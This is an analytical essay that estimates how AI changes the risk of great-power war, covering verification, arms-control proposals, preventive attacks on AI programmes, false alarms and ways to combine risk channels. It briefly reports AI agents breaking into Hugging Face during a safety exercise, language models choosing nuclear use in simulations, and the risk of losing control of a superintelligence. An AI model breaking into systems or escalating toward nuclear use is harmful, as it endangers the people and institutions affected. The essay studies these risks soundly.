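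The study is from 2018, before AI systems could do much of what its participants imagined. Later writers still disagree about the danger. In 2025, Fearon argued that nuclear deterrence would survive even AGI, while in 2026 Pruet and colleagues treated faster progress in undersea sensing as a serious possibility.

In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) finds that among pairs of nuclear-armed states, moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one is associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. One explanation is that states feel freer to threaten or skirmish with a rival when neither side fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. If so, AI that made those weapons easier to find might make governments more careful about starting disputes.

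The risk of great-power war can rise even when disputes become rarer, if each dispute is more dangerous. Suppose two nuclear powers with secure forces have ten disputes in 20 years, each with a 0.5% chance of growing into a great-power war. The total risk is 4.9%. If AI makes their forces vulnerable, they might have only two disputes, but with a 4% chance each, and the total risk would rise to 7.8%.

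## Work out what verification and commitment do

AI could help states check whether a rival is keeping an arms agreement. If AI inspection makes possible a missile treaty that would otherwise have failed, AI can lower the risk of war below its level in a world without AI. States may also want to check each other's AI, but this mostly removes a danger that AI created.

Suppose the 20-year risk of great-power war would be 10% without AI, and that fear of a rival's AI adds 3 points. A perfectly verified limit on AI would bring the risk from 13% back to 10%. If inspection by AI also made a missile treaty workable, and the treaty removed 2 of the original 10 points, the risk would fall to 8%.

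The 3 points matter to a government deciding whether to negotiate a limit on AI, but removing them doesn't make war less likely than it would have been without AI.

Even the other 2 points count only if people and ordinary instruments couldn't have verified the same treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union checked limits on their missiles with satellites from the 1970s and with site visits from the late 1980s, so a world without AI would have some verified treaties too.

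### Transparency against security

Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement, but the same information can help a rival attack that state. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analysed this trade-off in 2020, and a chapter by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in the collection by Kreps and colleagues builds on their analysis. If any inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose too much, rivals keep arming even though both would gain from a limit. The fear of exposure is reasonable, since American officials admitted in 1999 that spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons.

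Suppose A and B are considering a limit on mobile missiles. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B keeps the limit | B builds secretly |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | −4, 5 |
| A builds secretly | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 0. Open inspection would stop cheating. But if showing a rival where the missiles are reduces each state's security by 4, the treaty is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to each, less than the 0 each gets without one.

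Now suppose an AI inspector examines everything and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant" to the rival. If the information that still leaks lowers each side's payoff by 0.5, the treaty is worth 2.5 to each.

Inspection can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose the inspector catches a cheater with probability d, and the other state builds too when that happens. Cheating is then worth 5 × (1 − d) on average and honesty is worth 3, before subtracting the 0.5 that each side loses either way. Honesty is therefore the better choice if the inspector catches more than 40% of violations. If the inspector also wrongly accuses an honest state 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 46%.

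Both sides would have to trust the inspector a great deal. The state under inspection has to believe that the system can't leak, and its rival has to believe that decoys and undeclared sites can't fool the system. Both have to believe that nobody has tampered with it, which is difficult if one of them is much better at AI and could hide a back door. Accusations would also be hard to prove. B would deny a report of "not compliant", and A couldn't show its allies the evidence, because the inspector is designed to keep that evidence secret.

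The two sides would also have to agree on the questions in advance, because a state that could choose its own 20 yes-or-no questions could narrow a missile's position from a million possible places to one.

Simpler devices already use this principle. Britain and Norway jointly built a prototype that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or red light, depending on whether it detects weapons-grade plutonium. This device doesn't need AI, so the comparison world could have it too. AI might extend the idea to checks that a single detector can't do, such as whether a million images of roads and garages show more launchers than a treaty allows.

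No arms treaty relies on an AI inspector yet, and one couldn't enforce a treaty by itself. If it reported a violation, the other state would have to respond, for example by leaving the treaty and building its own missiles.

Such an inspector would also have little to check now, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a report from Russian state media, describes a joint declaration that November in which the United States, China and Russia pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but it mentions no new limits.

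### Inspecting AI itself

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. But to find out whether an AI model that plans deliveries also coordinates drones, they would need to see its code, its training data and how the army uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

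AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. A crewless warship needs no cabins, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could look like an ordinary one. Some existing kinds of arms control would then be harder to verify than in a world without AI.

However, governments can influence how recognisable a technology is. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept launching rockets from above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, though nobody did it to help inspectors.

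Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to do something similar on purpose by forming a cartel. Its members would agree on ways to mark military AI, such as cryptographic watermarks, separate chips and isolated networks. Military systems might also have to show their reasoning in a form that auditors can follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from its members.

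The cartel is only a proposal. Its members would have to enforce the rules themselves by conducting audits and denying technology to states that refuse to comply. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members barred India from sensitive nuclear technology until 2008. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the American chemical industry stood to lose $600 million a year if it was shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

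A watermark can show that a system is military, but a system without one isn't necessarily civilian, because a state with something to hide would leave the mark out. Inspectors would then again need the access that states refuse to give. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early standards make later cheating harder. Iran, for instance, had already accepted nuclear safeguards when it began to pursue weapons capabilities, which made its activities harder to conceal.

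They also acknowledge that the cartel can work only if a secret lead in AI is short and brings a limited advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. But states have little reason to fight a preventive war over AI under those conditions, so the cartel is least likely to work when the danger of such a war is greatest.

Most of the cartel's benefit would come from undoing harm caused by AI. The cartel could lower the risk of great-power war below the no-AI level only if the marks made weapons easier to recognise than they were before AI, and states then agreed on limits they couldn't otherwise have verified.

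Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about an agreement to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and wouldn't be integrated into the economy, so inspectors could look for it without exposing much else.

They also think rational states would want such a ban, because racing could provoke a war, the winner could lose control of its own system, and even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate enough power to end democracy at home. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning, and would race only if it expected the other to.

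For example, suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, both racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0. Each state then holds back if it is more than 50% confident that the other will, and verification only has to raise its confidence above that level. But a leader who is sure of controlling superintelligence might value racing alone at 5. That leader would race whatever the rival did, so a ban would need penalties as well as verification.

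Vaynman and Volpe focus mostly on AI spread across many weapons, while Katzke and Futerman focus on a single enormous project. A single project may well be easier to find, but companies also use enormous data centres for commercial models, and a secret project could share them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. No such ban exists, and even a perfect one would only remove a danger that would not exist in a world without AI.

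### AI mediators and arbiters

An AI mediator would help two governments find a deal, and an AI arbiter would decide whether they had kept it. Both could be useful in disputes over territory or trade that have nothing to do with AI, so they could in principle reduce the risk of war below what it would be in a world without AI.

Suppose each government tells the mediator in confidence what it would accept, and the mediator proposes a deal without revealing either answer. Secrecy doesn't remove the reason to lie. In the earlier example, where A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, B would understate that cost to the mediator, just as it would to A, if doing so got it a better deal.

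The mediator could ignore B's claims and propose the smaller demand, which B always accepts. But A would refuse, because it expects to gain more from the larger demand despite the risk of war. A more intelligent mediator couldn't fix this, because A already understands the situation.

AI could help more when governments have overlooked a deal that both would like. A language model could quickly draft and compare thousands of packages that link, say, fishing rights to tariffs. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that people discussing British political questions preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to ones written by human mediators. But those people had much less reason to bluff than governments on the brink of war.

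An arbiter deals with commitment problems. In the first example of preventive war, A couldn't commit to an even split because from next year it could take 0.9 of the good instead of 0.5. The extra 0.4 a year adds up to 4 over all later years. To make A keep the agreement, the arbiter would need the power to take away something worth more than 4 to A, not just the power to issue a ruling.

Human judges have the same problem. AI might decide faster and be harder to bribe, but each side would worry about who had trained it. No great power has agreed to obey an AI arbiter, and enforcement would depend on other states or on whoever held the assets at stake. Sputnik reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared in November that the International Criminal Court must respect the limits of its authority. They seem unlikely to accept an AI judge soon.

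### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if rivals feared that powerful AI would soon give it an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under the approach they call restraint, the United States would commit not to threaten the survival of other states, even if AI made this easy. They claim only that governments should weigh restraint against the other options, not that it is the best one.

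An American promise alone is weak. Even if the president who makes it is sincere, a later one could have far stronger AI and different aims. Voters might not punish that president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries might no longer be able to.

Spending money to demonstrate good intentions doesn't work either. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful United States, and 10 plus the value of everything it could later seize to an aggressive one. The aggressive country would match whatever the peaceful one would spend on reassurance, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

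A penalty that the United States faces only if it breaks its promise is more useful. It could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. In the example with the arbiter, collateral worth 5 would be enough to stop A from breaking the agreement. But if AI growth then made the disputed good ten times as valuable, A would gain 40 by breaking the agreement, and the same collateral would no longer be enough.

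The repayment date is also a problem, since the United States could wait until it had its money back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans ran them remotely.

The table lists their main ideas.

| Measure | What exists | What they propose | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | General promises to respect sovereignty, as in the UN Charter | A promise covering the use of powerful AI | American voters and foreign governments |
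| Rules for AI behaviour | Company documents that describe how a model should behave | Adding respect for other states' sovereignty | Developers and government auditors |
| Limits built into chips | Early designs that may need several more years | Blocking especially threatening capabilities | The hardware, if rivals can verify it |
| War powers | A duty to report the use of force to Congress within 48 hours | Consulting Congress before any first strike | Congress |
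| Escrow | Nothing comparable between great powers | American AI chips in a country outside US control | The host country, by seizing or destroying them |
| Active shields | Locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The weapons' own controls |

The stronger measures have serious problems. A country holding American chips could seize them on a pretext, and placing them there conflicts with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make the AI industry more resilient. Mueller makes the general point, in a chapter of the RAND collection, that a state can't maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

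Rules built into an AI system are also fragile, because anyone with access to the model can easily undo some kinds of safety training. Even a harmless system might help design a dangerous successor or an invention that the military could use without AI. An active shield has to recognise attacks reliably, and the rival has to believe that nobody can switch off the restriction.

Reassurance can even backfire. If the United States announced special oversight of secret AI weapons, China might conclude that such weapons were almost ready.

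It is easier to keep a rival from attacking if the rival is unsure that the danger is real. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can give a country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that, if it can, the United States will get there first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use this power to destroy China's independence. The combined risk is 12.5%. If China would attack only when the risk exceeded 10%, the United States would have to reduce the last probability from 50% to 40%. If China were certain about the first two steps, the United States would have to reduce it to 10%.

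Most of these measures would remove fears that AI created. Active shields could do more if they also made ordinary missiles unusable for a surprise attack. A law strengthening congressional control could prevent wars that have nothing to do with AI, but AI should get credit for it only if Congress wouldn't have passed it in a world without AI.

### The US–China incident channel

Washington and Beijing have begun much more modestly, with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced both after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The dialogue is officially called the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial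 intelligence".

These are confidence-building measures, modest steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other but do not limit their weapons. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should start talking regularly before they face an emergency.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, who expects an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country to be one likely reason for an alert. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have wondered whether Washington was behind it.

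Suppose China initially thinks that 40% of such intrusions are deliberate. If the United States warns China that an intrusion was accidental after 80% of accidents, but falsely does so after only 10% of deliberate intrusions, a warning would lower China's estimate to about 8%. If it sent the warning after 80% of both, China would learn nothing from it and the estimate would stay at 40%.

A channel can also make silence more alarming. If warnings follow the honest pattern, an intrusion without a warning has a 75% chance of being deliberate. But the American government might stay silent only because a company hadn't told it about an accident. Triolo therefore argues that both governments first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify, and probably assign technical staff. He adds that whether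 the channel survived tense periods would depend on how it protected sensitive information, so even a hotline involves some trade-off between transparency and security.

Confidence-building measures such as hotlines are cheap, reveal fewer secrets than inspections and create contacts that governments can use to negotiate stronger measures. But a government can refuse to answer a hotline call. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline also can't guarantee a declining state how its rival will behave in ten years. Its main benefit is to prevent misunderstandings about AI accidents, a risk that AI created, although officials might also use it in other crises.

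In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was no public information about who staffs the channel or what happens after an alert. It remains unclear whether the November round took place.

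Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

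VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. It would also be hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether a commander thought about an AI system's recommendation or just approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI.

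Relations were already tenser by the end of the month. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China called this "economic coercion". On 30 November the US government also warned American firms about growing risks in China, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

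## Work out the channels that raise risk

Most of the ways AI could lead to a great-power war have older versions. Warning systems raised false alarms about nuclear attacks decades before modern AI, and governments considered bombing their rivals' nuclear programmes long before AI data centres existed. An estimate of AI's effect should therefore count only what AI adds to each danger.

RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, describes six routes from AI to war:

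- A state gains a large military or economic advantage and sees a chance for aggression.
- A state attacks because it fears that a rival will gain such an advantage.
- War costs fewer lives and less money, so leaders start one more readily.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn to aggression abroad to distract an angry public.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
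- AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

They think these routes are unlikely to cause a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further protection.

But these restraints also exist in the comparison world, where they help to keep the risk low, so the signed effect depends on whether AI weakens them. Even an unlikely route can matter a good deal, because great-power war is itself unlikely. A route with a 1% chance of causing a war within 20 years would raise a 10% risk over the same period by about a tenth.

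### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, one of the four RAND researchers, considers preventive attack the route to war most relevant to a race for AGI. He uses the term to cover cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers as well as missile strikes on data centres. Many preventive attacks would therefore fall well short of war.

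*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when a state might be tempted to attack because of AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes its four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Powell's condition for preventive war includes the shift and the cost, but rests on the assumption that war would settle the matter.

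Suppose B would lose 10 if A built AGI and used it against B, and B thinks there is a 50% chance that A would do so, which makes B's expected loss 5. A missile strike has a 60% chance of stopping A's project, but B would lose 4 from retaliation. The strike would reduce B's expected loss from AGI by 3, which is less than the loss from retaliation, so B holds back. If B becomes certain that A would use AGI against it, the strike would reduce that expected loss by 6, so B attacks. Secret sabotage is worthwhile for B in both cases, even if it has only a 20% chance of success and B loses 0.5 by attempting it.

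Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the absolute probability of war is low. They found that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know that the technology works, and might already have weapons that would reduce its losses in an attack. A state that only fears a rival's monopoly has to guess whether the rival's project will succeed.

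According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to build AGI to keep its lead. Leaders would also have to believe they could attack without setting off a general war. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

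Some leaders already talk as if they held the more dangerous beliefs. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that policymakers treat falling behind in AI as total defeat, which they did not do in earlier arms races. It cites the claim in the Trump administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future". Germany stayed in the naval race with Britain between 1908 and 1912 despite launching 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and China deters the United States today with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Still, talk is a weak guide to what leaders would risk. Commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 surprised Americans in 2025, but no one bombed a data centre in response.

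Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the pressure to attack is much stronger. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance in AI, and argue that sabotage would be relatively easy. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. But in a passage quoted in *on the rationality of deterring asi*, they say that if milder measures failed, some leaders might consider physical attacks on data centres, and in dire circumstances states might turn to wider hostilities.

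The disagreement is largely about what leaders will believe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China will follow American AI closely and that American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret from it. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doubts this has little reason to attack. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case it would want to spy on American laboratories rather than sabotage them.

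The ease of sabotage also matters, but easier sabotage doesn't necessarily make war more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance of serious sabotage in the next 20 years, and a 2% chance that it grows into a great-power war. The risk of war from sabotage is then 0.6%. If sabotage is impractical but there is a 2% chance of missile strikes and a 30% chance that they lead to war, the risk is also 0.6%. Two researchers could disagree widely about how likely states are to attack AI projects and still agree about the risk of great-power war.

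The threat of sabotage might even prevent a war by discouraging states from seeking dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this approach for relying on threats of preventive war, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The two approaches conflict in practice. Burdette and Demelash want to disperse and harden data centres so that attacking them is less tempting, but hardening them would weaken a deterrent that depends on easy sabotage.

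Without AI there would be no AI programmes to attack, but states could still fear a rival's rise for other reasons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as did the Soviet Union in 1969. Neither attacked, which is some evidence that great powers are reluctant to attack each other even when they expect a dangerous shift in power.

An attack on an AI target isn't always an effect of AI. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as part of a war that had other causes. Mueller points out that the United States and China might similarly attack each other's AI industries in a war over Taiwan.

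### Fear of a disarming strike

The pressure to attack would be much weaker if a state with nuclear weapons could survive a rival's AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it could. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks both are unlikely.

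A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could test the whole operation beforehand. If the strike takes 5,000 independent steps and each works 99.999% of the time, it has a 95% chance of success, but if each works 99.99% of the time, that chance falls to 61%. An attacker would find it very hard to tell which reliability figure was right. AGI could improve simulations of the strike, but they would still rest on assumptions that nobody could check.

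The defender also has many ways to respond, even without AGI. It can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

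Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state with far better AI can lose such a crisis to one that cares more about the outcome. He concludes that reaching AGI first wouldn't let a state conquer a nuclear rival, so the fear of being second doesn't justify a preventive attack.

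This argument is strong for invasions of a nuclear power's homeland, but weaker for disputes over other territory. Fearon acknowledges that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If both sides had such AI, he guesses it would favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground. But a temporary lead could tempt one side to start a war that then escalates.

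Mueller in effect replies that the prospect of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike is impossible, much as Geist and Lohn argued about tracking systems. He argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do, and that a leader who wrongly believes a rival will soon be able to carry out such a strike may attack first. Americans made a similar mistake in the 1950s, when they believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers, both gaps were mythical, but belief in them contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

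Fearon and Mueller can both be right, because A must be nearly certain that a disarming strike will work before launching one, while B can be frightened by a small chance that it will, particularly in a crisis. If B thinks there is a 5% chance that A's system works and a 1 in 10,000 chance that A will attack this week, its risk of being disarmed this week is 1 in 200,000. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 40%, the risk rises to 2%, even though B still thinks the system has only a 5% chance of working. B might then put its weapons on high alert, which A could mistake for preparations to attack.

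Fearon concedes much of this. He doubts that better prospects for a first strike would lead to a planned attack, but he sees more danger from mutual fear in an intense crisis. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy, though he admits the resulting arms race would also be dangerous.

Governments have feared disarming strikes since the early Cold War, and improvements in ordinary sensors and missiles would sustain that fear even without AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes American, Chinese and Russian efforts to close perceived gaps in their nuclear deterrents, including with tactical weapons meant to be more usable in regional wars. Much of that build-up belongs in the comparison world. AI adds to the fear of disarming strikes through its effect on tracking and through exaggerated claims about it.

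### Cheaper wars and unrest at home

If AI replaces soldiers with robots, a leader may expect to lose fewer votes or allies by going to war. In the first bargaining example, halving what each side would lose by fighting shrinks the range of deals that avoid war from 0.5–0.75 to 0.55–0.675. Smaller losses therefore leave less room for error but don't cause a war by themselves.

The evidence that robots make war more popular is weak. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for intervention in a proposed scenario. Moral arguments mattered most. But cheap weapons could tempt a leader even if they don't sway the public, especially where public opinion has little influence.

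The effect on the risk of great-power war is probably small. Robots can reduce military casualties, but they can't protect cities from nuclear missiles. Remotely piloted drones would replace some soldiers even without AI, so only the further reduction in casualties counts as an effect of AI.

AI could also cause unrest by putting many people out of work, and a government might then seek a conflict abroad to distract the public. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis, but they didn't expect Britain to fight for the islands. A leader who wants a distraction has little reason to choose a nuclear-armed great power as the target, although a quarrel with one of its allies could escalate. Recessions and financial crises would cause unrest without AI too. If AI made people much richer and governments shared the gains widely, there could be less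 unrest than in the comparison world.

### Faster crises and machine errors

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a report of incoming nuclear missiles and decide how to respond. AI Frontiers warns that hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes. These weapons aren't much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI-enabled navigation and control lets them manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later. Under time pressure, leaders tend to settle on the first ideas proposed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials suggested some of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to reject them.

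Many of these weapons would probably exist without modern AI, though they might manoeuvre less well. Submarines near an enemy's coast have also been able to shorten warning times since the Cold War. A short warning is most dangerous for a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons if it waits. A government with a secure second-strike capability can wait until the missiles land before deciding how to respond, even if that would be politically hard.

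Machine errors also have a long history. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles and refused to report the alert as a confirmed attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

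One counterargument is that people will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that a King's College London simulation study, in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, is a poor guide to real crises because no government is likely to give a model that choice. American law calls for a human to remain involved, and leaders don't want to give up the most important decision they could ever make. In China, one person has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI in nuclear decisions. Militaries also have little to gain from using AI this way, since most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

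This is convincing for the launch decision, but AI can also affect the decision indirectly. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways existing AI could contribute to a decision to go to war. It could advise leaders, who tend to trust computer-generated answers too much, or control automated defences whose response starts the fighting. A president can keep full control of nuclear weapons and still rely on a false report like the one about the Chinese ship.

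Petrov prevented a possible disaster because he doubted the machine. Suppose that without AI a warning system raises four serious false alarms in 20 years and officers accept 1% of them. The expected number of accepted false alarms is 0.04. If AI halves the false alarms but officers trust it more and accept 3%, the expected number rises to 0.06. If they remain as sceptical as before, it falls to 0.02. Thorne gives a reason for concern in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*. In an experiment he worked on, non-specialists couldn't tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. Trained officers might do better, but probably not if they had only a few minutes.

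Automated defences could remove even that check. Two groups of underwater drones might fire on each other before anyone ashore knew they had met. Both governments would still have to decide whether to escalate after such a clash, and Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. But that evidence comes from incidents in which people did most of the fighting and could usually stop it, so it is less reassuring if machines can sink several ships in the first minute.

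### Which dangers are new

AI creates the risk of attacks on AI programmes, and most of the ways in which autonomous weapons could start a battle that nobody ordered. The fear of a disarming strike, short warning times, false alarms, bad advice, wars with few losses and wars of distraction are older than AI, which can only reduce or increase these risks.

An estimate should treat the two groups differently. Suppose attacks on AI programmes carry a 1% risk of great-power war over 20 years, and false alarms carry a 1.5% risk with AI and a 1% risk without it. False alarms are the larger danger, but AI adds only 0.5 percentage points of risk through them, compared with 1 point through attacks on AI programmes. That 1 point may be too high, because without AI the United States and China might have competed just as fiercely over another technology. If that rivalry had carried a 0.3% risk of war,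 the 1 point would fall to 0.7.

If the comparison world has AI frozen at its 2026 level, both of the new dangers already exist there to some degree. Governments already have AI programmes that a rival might want to sabotage, and some weapons can already complete an attack on their own, such as drones that can continue after jamming cuts their link to the operator. Thorne cites Ukraine's defence ministry, which in August 2026 counted over 70 systems based on AI or computer vision that were helping its forces hit targets.

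## Add up the channels with their signs

A researcher can combine the channels by giving each one a risk multiplier, above 1 if it raises the risk of war and below 1 if it lowers it. The annual hazard with AI is the annual hazard in the comparison world multiplied by all of these numbers.

Suppose the baseline hazard in the comparison world is 0.5% a year, excluding all of AI's effects. The multipliers are invented.

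| Channel | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Shifts of power between rivals | 1.8 |
| Faster crises | 1.2 |
| Better intelligence | 0.8 |
| Verification of agreements | 0.9 |

The product is about 1.56, so AI raises the hazard from 0.5% to 0.78% a year. The ten-year risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.0078)¹⁰, or about 7.5%, compared with 4.9% in the comparison world.

Counting only the two harmful channels would give a product of 2.16, an annual hazard of 1.08% and a ten-year risk of 10.3%. AI would seem to add 5.4 percentage points of risk, about twice the 2.6 points it adds when all four channels are counted. If the multipliers for intelligence and verification were 0.6 and 0.7, the full product would be 0.91, so AI would lower the risk, and leaving those two channels out would give the wrong sign.

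The choice of channels matters as much as the numbers. For instance, RAND's six routes from AI to war all raise the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions a channel missing from the table that could lower it: AI could speed up economic growth, which might ease tensions and make scarcity a rarer cause of conflict. The paper also suggests that AGI might help states make binding commitments, but a state can commit to a threat as well as a promise. If two rivals both bound themselves to fight over an island, neither could back down. The multiplier for commitments could therefore be above or below 1.

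*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how smaller wars could lead to a great-power war. One of its models multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers get involved on opposite sides, the chance that their involvement escalates, and the chance that attempts to de-escalate fail.

The model has no numbers in it, but suppose two smaller wars start each year, and the three chances are 10%, 25% and 10%. The hazard of great-power war is then 0.5% a year. If AI raises the chances to 12%, 30% and 15%, the hazard rises to 1.08%. But if AI also gives governments better warning and crisis management, so that de-escalation fails only 5% of the time instead of 15%, the hazard is 0.36%, which is lower than the 0.5% without AI.

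The sign can therefore depend on a small failure rate that is very hard to measure. Kempkey and colleagues note that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts led to a direct war between the superpowers, and they credit de-escalation that sometimes barely succeeded. If de-escalation fails 2% of the time instead of 1%, the risk of direct war doubles.

They judge that AI is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk through proxy wars, but they stress that this expresses their confidence in the direction of the effect, not an estimate of its size. A researcher can't turn such a judgement into a multiplier of, say, 1.5 without further evidence. Counting how many channels raise the risk and how many lower it doesn't establish the net effect either, since one large effect can outweigh several small ones.

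### When multiplication fails

Multiplying assumes that each channel changes the hazard by the same proportion whatever the others do. The alternative is to add the changes in risk. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting medical studies, explains that relative risks lead to a multiplicative model and risk differences to an additive one, but that neither model points to a particular biological mechanism. Neither model points to a particular cause of war either, so the researcher has to consider how the channels work.

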